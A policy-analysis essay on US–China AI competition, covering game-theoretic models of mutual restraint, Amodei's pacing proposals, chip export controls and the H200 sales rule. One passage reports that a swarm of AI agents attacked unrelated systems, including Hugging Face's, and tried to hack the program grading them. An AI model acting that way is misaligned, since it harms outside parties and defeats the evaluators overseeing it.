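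In reality developers make this choice over and over, and a country that discovers it has been cheated can start racing too. Suppose each side holds back until it catches the other cheating, and then races for good. Cheating goes unnoticed for k periods. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each side gives to the next period compared with the present one. A side that keeps its promise gets 3 in every period. A cheat gets 4 for k periods and 1 in every period after that. Adding up both streams, with each later period counting for less, shows that keeping the promise is at least as good when

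δ^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

The numerator, 4 − 3, is what a cheat gains in each period before discovery, and the denominator, 4 − 1, is how far its payoff drops in each period afterwards. At δ = 0.8, restraint holds if detection takes four periods, since 0.8^4 is about 0.41, which is above one third. It fails if detection takes five, since 0.8^5 is about 0.33, just below one third. Keeping the promise yields a total payoff of 15, while cheating yields 13.9 with four periods of secrecy and 15.1 with five. The extra period makes cheating the better choice, even though neither side's trustworthiness has changed.

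This calculation puts the weak form of the argument in numbers, but it assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once the other side finds out, which may be wrong for AI. If the cheat has built something that lets it stay ahead, it might go on getting 2 in each period instead of 1, and the threshold rises from a third to a half. At δ = 0.8, restraint is then the better choice only if cheating can stay secret for no more than three periods. If the cheat goes on getting 3 or more, cheating is better however patient the government is. Expecting the contest to end soon also weakens the case for restraint, because it lowers δ. A government that sees an even chance of the race being decided within the current period can't sensibly put δ above 0.5, and in the original game it would then keep its promise only if the other side could detect cheating after a single period.

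Both sides may also dislike racing more than the first game assumes. If a hurried winner is likely to lose control of what it has built, each country might like mutual restraint best of all:

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now neither side has a reason to cheat a partner that is holding back, but holding back alone is still the worst result. Suppose the United States thinks the probability that China will hold back is p. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better only if p is above one half. Two governments that sincerely want restraint will therefore race if each thinks the other is even slightly more likely to race than to hold back.

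Which game the two countries are in depends on what their leaders believe about AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a view, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds AI with broadly human abilities wins. Leaders who believe that are in the first game. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that truly convincing evidence of danger to every country might change the two governments' behaviour, and he advised people who wanted a pause to look for it first. Such evidence could move both governments into the second game, though they would still have to reassure each other.

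### A broken promise and a kept one

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. Around the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. It and the military's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

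In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

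A government broke its word on a large scale, and outsiders couldn't establish this for fourteen years, despite a fatal accident during that time. With the first game's payoffs and one-year periods, a delay that long makes cheating worthwhile for any government that values next year's payoffs at less than about 92 per cent of this year's. Biopreparat is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, where the same data centre can serve hospitals and the army. The distrust was mutual. The United States had given up its own biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly continuing it.

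The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 turned out much better. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has carried out such a test since. Radioactive dust from some of their underground tests drifted across borders, which was arguably a breach. This treaty has no inspectors either, but it didn't need them because each side could detect a test in the air from far away by sampling radioactive dust, and the United States began using satellites to look for the flashes that year. The negotiators left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections.

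The three governments trusted each other no more in 1963 than in 1972, but in 1963 they promised only what the others could see. They also gave up fairly little, since they could move their tests underground. A country would give up more by slowing AI, and a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. The discussion of mutual restraint covers whether other methods could show it.

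### A lead as time for safety

Even if the United States can't rely on China to slow down, it can itself slow down by as much as it is ahead. Amodei made this argument to ChinaTalk when the interviewer asked how someone who had warned about racing could support export controls. If the two countries were level, he said, both would rationally keep pushing, and Americans would have to fear both an unsafe Chinese system and Chinese domination. But if the United States were two years ahead, perhaps it could "spend six months of those two years" making its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead.

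A country can get such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei thought some speeding up would be necessary, but the faster a country moves, the less time it has to be careful. He liked export controls because they lengthen the lead without reducing that time. Opponents of American safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He thought the controls might let the United States pass such laws without losing its lead, but he was far from sure and said the approach might prove futile.

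The example works only if the American lead is the right size. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one and growing. By the arithmetic used earlier for Anthropic's figures, that should give a lead of 11 to 20 months. But Anthropic estimates the present lead at "at least several months", and a six-month pause could use up all of that.

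If American companies paused and released nothing new for six months, their lead over Chinese developers might shrink by less than six months. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Nobody seems to know by how much, and the effect would be smaller if the United States succeeded in stopping distillation.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

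*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that by September 2026 the time for care had come, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading them. This did little harm, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

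He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he doesn't mean stopping training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

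1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team from outside, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check that the company is following its own safety rules, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
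3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The heads of SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support within hours, according to a timeline in Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

The third premise appears in the plan almost word for word. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if they slow by more. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, to protect the lead, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines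 for making them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation and protect AI companies better against theft.

Amodei's conditions for a deal with China follow the weak form of the argument. As The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) summarizes them, an agreement would have to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. The 1963 test ban met both conditions. Shultz reports that in a later CBS News interview, Amodei thought the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons, but would go no further.

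In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) describes the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He calls a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Most of the essay is about American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, let the government block dangerous models, and impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

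Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily, trying out a 14-day waiting period and delaying one large training run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of such measures using a model of AI progress built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

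These are middle values from very wide ranges, but a delay of two to five months would probably fit within the present US lead over China. If so, the United States could adopt everything Amodei proposes for now without any Chinese restraint, and premise three isn't yet an obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei makes a similar reply, saying that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills.

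The extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk is about as long as the whole lead Anthropic expects from tighter controls by 2028. By his estimate, the controls alone might provide just enough time, but using the whole lead on safety would leave the two countries level at the most dangerous moment, which is the situation he most wants to avoid. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has, so it probably can't be done without an agreement with China.

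Some critics reject even the smaller delays. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and American models couldn't compete for the same users if they required inspectors and an owner able to withdraw them. Losing those users would be a real disadvantage, but a different one from falling behind in capability, and making a company wait before using its best model internally would hardly add to it.

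Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, instead disputes the second premise. He doubts that a better model turns so easily into military dominance, which also takes factories, minerals, energy and trained people. He also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume that it will obey the Chinese state. Amodei isn't inconsistent, because he addresses both possibilities in a passage that Bauschard quotes. Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that if they kept control they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard's first objection still stands, because Amodei gives AI-driven drones as an example but doesn't say how large a Chinese lead would have to be before it mattered.

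### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese official could swap the countries' names in the first four of the six premises and agree with all six. Chinese developers can't safely slow down unless American ones do, and they can't check whether American ones have. President Trump gave the official more reason to doubt American restraint when he responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In 2018, his first administration left the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits.

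An American company's promise doesn't bind its government either. Shultz points out that Anthropic has had to negotiate with the Pentagon over forbidding a few uses of its models, and that the United States is the country now relying on AI for military dominance. He also objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

None of this refutes the fourth premise. If an unchecked promise is worth little, it's worth little from anyone, so both governments have the same problem. The symmetry does weaken the strong form, which requires China to be less reliable than other countries. Amodei treats the two differently mainly because he expects an authoritarian government to use powerful AI badly. That supports premise two, about the harm of a Chinese lead, but has no bearing on whether Beijing would keep its word.

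One relevant difference is that secrets probably come out faster in the United States. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he told a huge audience on X that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. METR also published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In the repeated game, k is therefore smaller for American cheating, so China needs to trust less than the United States does. This advantage would disappear if the important work moved into secret government projects.

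### Whether American developers would use the time

A lead makes caution possible, but a company could instead use it to win customers or get further ahead, and Amodei's six months of safety work would then never happen. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, and only then use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects less than a month of lead to remain by then.

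That figure can be right even if the United States is a year ahead of China. What often matters to a single company is its lead over its nearest American competitor, and a company that pauses alone gives up that lead before the country loses its own. Export controls don't change this. American companies can use the national lead for safety only if they all slow down together, so the whole argument depends on the second step of Amodei's plan.

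He had already replied in the 2025 interview that American companies "can all be brought under the same law". Anthropic can adopt a costly safety practice knowing that its rivals will have to follow, but no such law governs the United States and China. The difference is real, but so far it is only a potential one. In June, Ferguson described both races, between companies and between superpowers, as unregulated in any meaningful sense. The federal law that Amodei outlined in November was still only a proposal.

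Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the voluntary parts will work in the meantime. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank supervisors have power because the government appoints them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices at its invitation, for a fraction of what its staff earn, will sooner or later apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by asking Congress to make the evaluators compulsory. Until Congress acts, American restraint also depends on promises that outsiders can't easily check.

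Anyone who supports the controls to gain time for safety therefore has at least as much reason to want American safety laws. Without those laws, the controls may still serve the military purposes discussed earlier, but the argument from restraint does not support them.

### Whether the controls make restraint less likely

The last objection is that the controls help produce the behaviour they are meant to guard against. Part of this objection concerns language. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being described as a "grave danger". Governments have negotiated after much worse insults, so this is probably a minor obstacle.

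Fear of falling behind is a more serious one. In the second game, being the only side to hold back was worth 0, so each side needed to think the other more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. A country with a long lead has less to fear from a broken promise. If being the only one to hold back is worth 0.5 to it, it can hold back once it thinks the other side more than a third likely to do so. A country that is already behind has more to fear, and if that result is worth −1, it needs to think the other side more than two-thirds likely to hold back. By widening the gap, the controls make restraint less risky for the United States and riskier for China. The numbers are illustrative, but others would move the thresholds in the same directions.

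Bauschard adds a danger that neither game includes. An American advantage that Washington sees as a margin of safety "could look like a closing window" to China. If Beijing thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, it might act first, for instance against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips.

Supporters can answer that the controls also give Beijing a reason to bargain, since it wants the chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) accepts that China won't agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which it would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. This works only if Beijing believes that the pressure will ease once it agrees. Amodei's formula of coordinating with China while "holding the line" on export controls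 seems to rule out Washington's most obvious concession. He may be right that selling the chips would do more harm than a deal would do good, but then the controls are a substitute for Chinese restraint and can't easily be used to obtain it.

Lifland would take the steps in the opposite order. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race anyway. He would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China and look for ways to slow China down. The Patriot Post's objection to Amodei applies more strongly to this plan, because the United States would have to hold back before it could know whether China would do the same. The danger depends on the length of the American lead and on how quickly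 Washington would notice that China was still racing.

Export controls have not prevented talks between the two countries so far. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, with the controls in force, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. However, a hotline doesn't slow either side's AI development, so it is weak evidence about whether China would accept limits on its own development while the United States withheld advanced chips.

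## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and several officials in the Trump administration think that some sales of advanced chips to China help the United States, whereas the arguments so far imply that every such chip that reaches China is a loss. They also want the United States to stay ahead, but they care about who supplies the world's AI industry as well as who has the best models. Huang (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers.

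Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put the case more bluntly in July 2025, just after the government had promised Nvidia licences for the H20. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). In Quartz's fuller account, Lutnick thought China could build its own chips, so the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that leaving Huawei the whole Chinese market would give it the scale to compete abroad.

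### How Nvidia's software holds its customers

The argument for selling chips to China relies on CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007 so that people could write general-purpose programs for its graphics chips. CUDA includes extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that turns code into instructions for Nvidia's chips, and libraries of ready-made routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices. Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code themselves because they use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA routines for them.

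Huawei has an equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software called CANN, and PyTorch can call that instead, so a standard model may run on Huawei's Ascend chips after small changes. Getting it to run fast is harder. Developers speed up their models with "kernels", small programs written for a particular chip's memory and arithmetic units. A kernel for Nvidia's H200 won't work on an Ascend, so engineers have to rewrite it and tune it again. They also have to check that the model still gives good results, because chips can round numbers differently. Finally, they have to fix communication faults that may appear only when thousands of chips work together.

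Developers' habits matter because this work accumulates. Each person who fixes a fault makes the system better for the next user. Researchers usually publish new methods as code for Nvidia's chips because most of them have those chips, and students learn the tools that employers use. A rival could build a chip as fast as Nvidia's and still lack the software and the developers trained to use it. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that half the world's AI developers were in China and that the United States shouldn't give them up.

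Huang was also thinking of customers outside China. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and he said they still built them on Nvidia's technology. If they had only Huawei's chips, they would tune their models for those. A company in India or the Middle East that wanted to run such a model would then have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too.

Patel doubted that the hold was that strong. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Selling Teslas and iPhones in China also didn't stop Chinese companies from building successful electric cars and phones. Huang replied that people can easily change their brand of car, but not their computing platform. He cited x86, the design behind most personal computers for decades, and ARM, its counterpart in phones.

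Both have a point, because the cost of moving depends much more on the software than on the number of chips. Suppose moving a family of models takes 100 engineers one year and costs $30 million. For a company that spends $3 billion a year on chips, that is 1 per cent of its chip budget, and a slightly cheaper chip would repay it. But for a start-up that spends $3 million, it is ten times the budget. Apple, which controls its own software, moved its Macs from x86 to ARM between 2020 and 2023, while most Windows computers still use x86.

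CUDA therefore probably has its weakest hold on companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek, which can afford to switch to other software and which most worry those who want to deny China chips. It has a stronger hold on the many smaller developers who adapt and run other people's models. That could still help Nvidia sell chips around the world, but it gives Washington less influence over the companies that build China's most capable AI.

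### Huawei's market and Nvidia's research

A chipmaker with many orders can spread the cost of a design over more chips, pay for the next design, and learn from customers what doesn't work. Huang told Patel that the controls had given these advantages to Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Huawei had just had a record year, several other Chinese chip companies had gone public, and Nvidia had lost most of its once very large share of the Chinese market.

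Patel answered that Huawei would struggle abroad anyway because its chips use an older, 7-nanometre manufacturing process, while Nvidia is moving towards 1.6-nanometre. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. Huang thought this mattered less than people assumed. He said Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after Hopper, was fifty times better than Hopper, although its transistors had improved by only about 75 per cent. He attributed the rest to chip design, networking and software, which Chinese engineers can also improve.

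The same argument about volume applies to Nvidia, whose Chinese sales help to pay for American research. This was a serious argument in the year to January 2025, when customers in China and Hong Kong brought in about $17 billion, 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue and more than it spent on research and development, but it is much weaker now. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, so Nvidia could lose them without having to cut research.

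The argument about Huawei is stronger, but Patel noticed a tension in it. Huang said that China would manage without Nvidia's chips, but also that Chinese companies would choose them over Huawei's if they could. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. This reconciles the two claims but does not establish how much computing power China gains from each sale.

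Selling H200s to China can do a lot to hold Huawei back only if Huawei is short of customers. If it has unsold chips or idle production capacity, an H200 may simply replace some Ascends, and China gains little computing power. If Huawei can already sell every chip it is able to make, an H200 adds to China's total and takes no business from Huawei. Huawei may also be short of capacity now and short of customers later, in which case selling chips would help Chinese AI immediately and hurt Huawei only after some years.

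Patel accepted that China might eventually out-manufacture everyone, but he argued that the next few years were critical because AI models were becoming capable of serious cyberattacks. Huang asked which year was the critical one. Like the case for denial, Huang's case depends heavily on how long the contest lasts. It is much stronger if the two countries will compete for decades than if AI will soon determine the balance of power.

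### The H200 decision

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. This was a much bigger concession than the H20. Lutnick had said in July that China was getting America's "fourth best" chip. By TPP, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20:

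| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | Share of the B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1 | 7% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 6.7 | 44% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 15 | 100% |

The government collects its 25 per cent through an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge on sales to China would invite a legal challenge. AsiaOne explains that the government instead charges the tariff when H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales, it would come to $600 million. The payment gives the government a financial interest in the trade, but it isn't a security measure, because it doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military.

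The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule contains nothing about keeping Chinese developers dependent on American software. It consists mostly of conditions, which are easier to understand alongside the concerns that prompted them.

The ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth exclude Blackwell, which addresses the worry that China would get the best chips. The memory ceiling also stops Nvidia from selling China a more powerful chip designed like the H20, with slow arithmetic but very fast memory. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one that just fits under the ceilings, as it did after earlier rules.

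Another is that American customers would have to wait. Exporters must certify that their sales to China won't delay any American order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

The rule also limits quantity, so that China's computing power doesn't overtake America's. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that product that the seller has shipped to American customers since it came out. Americans have also bought newer chips, so the cap is well below half of their total computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they had bought two million H200s and four million B200s. China could then buy a million H200s, which would equal about 9 per cent of the American total. The cap also stops growing once Americans stop buying the H200. However, it applies to each product separately, so China could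 buy AMD's chips as well, and it doesn't count chips that China makes or smuggles.

Before a shipment leaves the country, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the shipment contains what the licence describes. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale.

The remaining conditions are meant to keep the Chinese military from using the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military use, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power must screen the customers who rent it. It must not give military users access to any algorithm trained on the chips, or pass the parameters of such a model to anyone the licence application didn't name. Read literally, the last rule would stop a company like Alibaba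 from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on H200s.

BIS can check the performance, testing and American sales figures in the United States. Its checks on the military conditions depend heavily on what Chinese buyers tell the exporter, although it reserves the right to verify this by any method it thinks appropriate. People who distrust promises of Chinese restraint have the same reason to distrust these assurances.

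The approvals have added to this concern. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) describes a congressional committee's report that BIS had approved 21 of the applications it had received by 11 May 2026, for 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips. The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. At least 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

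### What the critics reply

Critics say selling chips to China does immediate harm for uncertain benefits. A Chinese company can start using an H200 as soon as it installs it, while American influence over its developers would take years to grow. Amodei estimates that better methods make AI four times cheaper each year. At that rate, if China's stock of chips doubled and America's stayed the same, China could match a given American model about six months sooner. If both countries were also tripling their stocks every year, China could match it a little over three months sooner.

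The 880,000 approved chips would be a large addition in absolute terms. A training run of 10^25 operations takes ten thousand H100s a month. The approved chips would finish it in about eight hours if someone could make them all work together efficiently. But China has received far fewer chips than BIS approved.

Huang told Patel that it would be bad if a Chinese company were first to build a model that could find security holes throughout American software, even if it used Nvidia's chips. He proposed that America stay ahead and agree with China on how not to use the technology. He compared restricting AI chips to restricting memory chips or electricity, which also help people build AI. That comparison doesn't answer the objection, because the United States already controls exports of the most advanced memory chips on the grounds that they help build AI.

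Some critics would accept sales on stricter terms. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed capping the chips sold to China at slightly better than the best it could make in large numbers, and its total computing power at 10 per cent of America's. This fits Lutnick's phrase about staying one step ahead better than the H200 policy does, because BIS set its ceilings around an American product, and the H200 may be much more than one step ahead. Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C chips at a third to a half of the H200's. Huang replied that Chinese companies simply used twice as many of them.

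A more basic objection is that Beijing can end the dependence whenever it chooses. In China, talk of foreigners selling something addictive reminds people of the nineteenth-century opium trade, and some senior leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting. The government then told large technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to the news site OODA Loop, citing the Financial Times. Lutnick later told senators that Beijing wasn't letting cloud companies buy the H200 either, because it wanted them to invest in Chinese chips (Washington Examiner, *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*).

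Beijing's control over how much of the market Huawei gets is a serious problem for the plan to deny Huawei a captive market. Beijing can let in enough American chips to relieve the worst shortages and reserve the remaining demand for Huawei. The United States would then strengthen China's AI industry by selling chips, without getting much of the benefit. If Beijing instead banned imports completely, Chinese companies would do without better chips, and the American offer would have done the United States little harm.

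American policy has also weakened the dependence that selling chips is supposed to create. After the policy reversals of 2025, Chinese companies have good reason to learn to use Huawei's chips even while they can buy Nvidia's. Selling works best as a long-term policy, but Chinese buyers can't count on Washington to keep allowing it.

### Who profits

Nvidia has more to gain from chip sales to China than anyone else. The H20 licence requirement alone led it to write off about $4.5 billion in 2025, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and Huang has put the Chinese market at around $50 billion a year. Huang complains that the other side's position also serves one company's interests. He asked Patel why he was so concerned with a single company's AI model, then told him that the United States was giving up the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company".

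Critics also point to Trump's Nvidia stock. He owns between $11 million and $55 million of it, according to a Reuters review cited in *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (China Money Network, 2026). The White House says that outside financial institutions manage his investments and that he can't direct them. In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and said his friends in the administration stood to make money too, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

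As with Anthropic's stake in the controls, these interests are a reason to check Nvidia's claims about its hold on developers against other evidence.

### The administration divided

The disagreement inside the administration became public on 13 November 2026, when Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained on television about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The US government is investigating Megaspeed over possible diversion of chips, and the company denies wrongdoing. Bessent said that Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put it on an export control list, but the decision was up to Commerce. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, call this an unusually public rebuke and cite a New York Times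 report that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits.

Bessent added that Trump had made clear China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. Taken literally, that would rule out the H200. A week later, however, Bessent accepted the H200 policy and said no further restrictions on those sales were necessary now that BIS had limited remote access. In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also played down his differences with Lutnick, and Trump said he had not lost confidence in Lutnick.

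Bessent and Lutnick both supported selling the H200, and their public disagreement was mainly about how strictly to police Chinese access abroad. Officials below them disagreed about the licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS says that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements and that it has told Congress about rejections as well as approvals.

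The stronger opposition is in Congress. After Huang's return, lawmakers of both parties called for tighter control of China's access to chips, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). The conflict is likely to grow, according to *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026), because the White House wants steady relations with Beijing and Democrats are about to take control of Congress. Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

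In early December the January rule was still in force and BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case, but the trade had stopped soon after it began. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). The $2.4 billion quarter followed, but on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia later confirmed that it still had approvals when it stopped.

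## The case for mutual restraint, and whether it could be verified

The United States can block or allow chip sales on its own, but restraint that binds both countries needs China's consent. People who want such restraint disagree about how export controls affect the chances of getting it. The Chinese government and some American critics regard the controls as an attempt to contain China, and think they destroy the trust that cooperation on AI safety needs. Others want a binding agreement with inspections, which would make trust less important, and can accept the controls until there is one.

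### Beijing's reply to Amodei

Amodei published his call to slow AI development on Saturday, 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi Jinping was due to meet President Trump in Washington. On Monday a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was more conciliatory on Tuesday. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he said AI's speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

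The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, was much harsher. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A news story, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes Amodei's estimate that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

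Beijing is therefore right that the chip measures are meant to hold China back. Amodei wants Chinese AI to progress more slowly than it otherwise would, and in 2022 Sullivan made it official policy to seek the largest possible lead. The charge that safety is only a pretext is less convincing, because Amodei also asks American companies, including his own, to slow down.

Governments often seek a rival's cooperation while restricting its access to technology. The United States kept advanced computers from Soviet buyers throughout the Cold War and still signed several arms treaties with Moscow. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in the news story, finds it contradictory to want China's cooperation while restricting China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute makes a more precise complaint. As The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown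 call* (2026) summarizes it, Washington asks for collaboration while limiting the computing power that would make it possible. Her objection is fair if the collaboration is joint research, which requires chips, but it doesn't apply to an agreement not to train very large models, which requires none.

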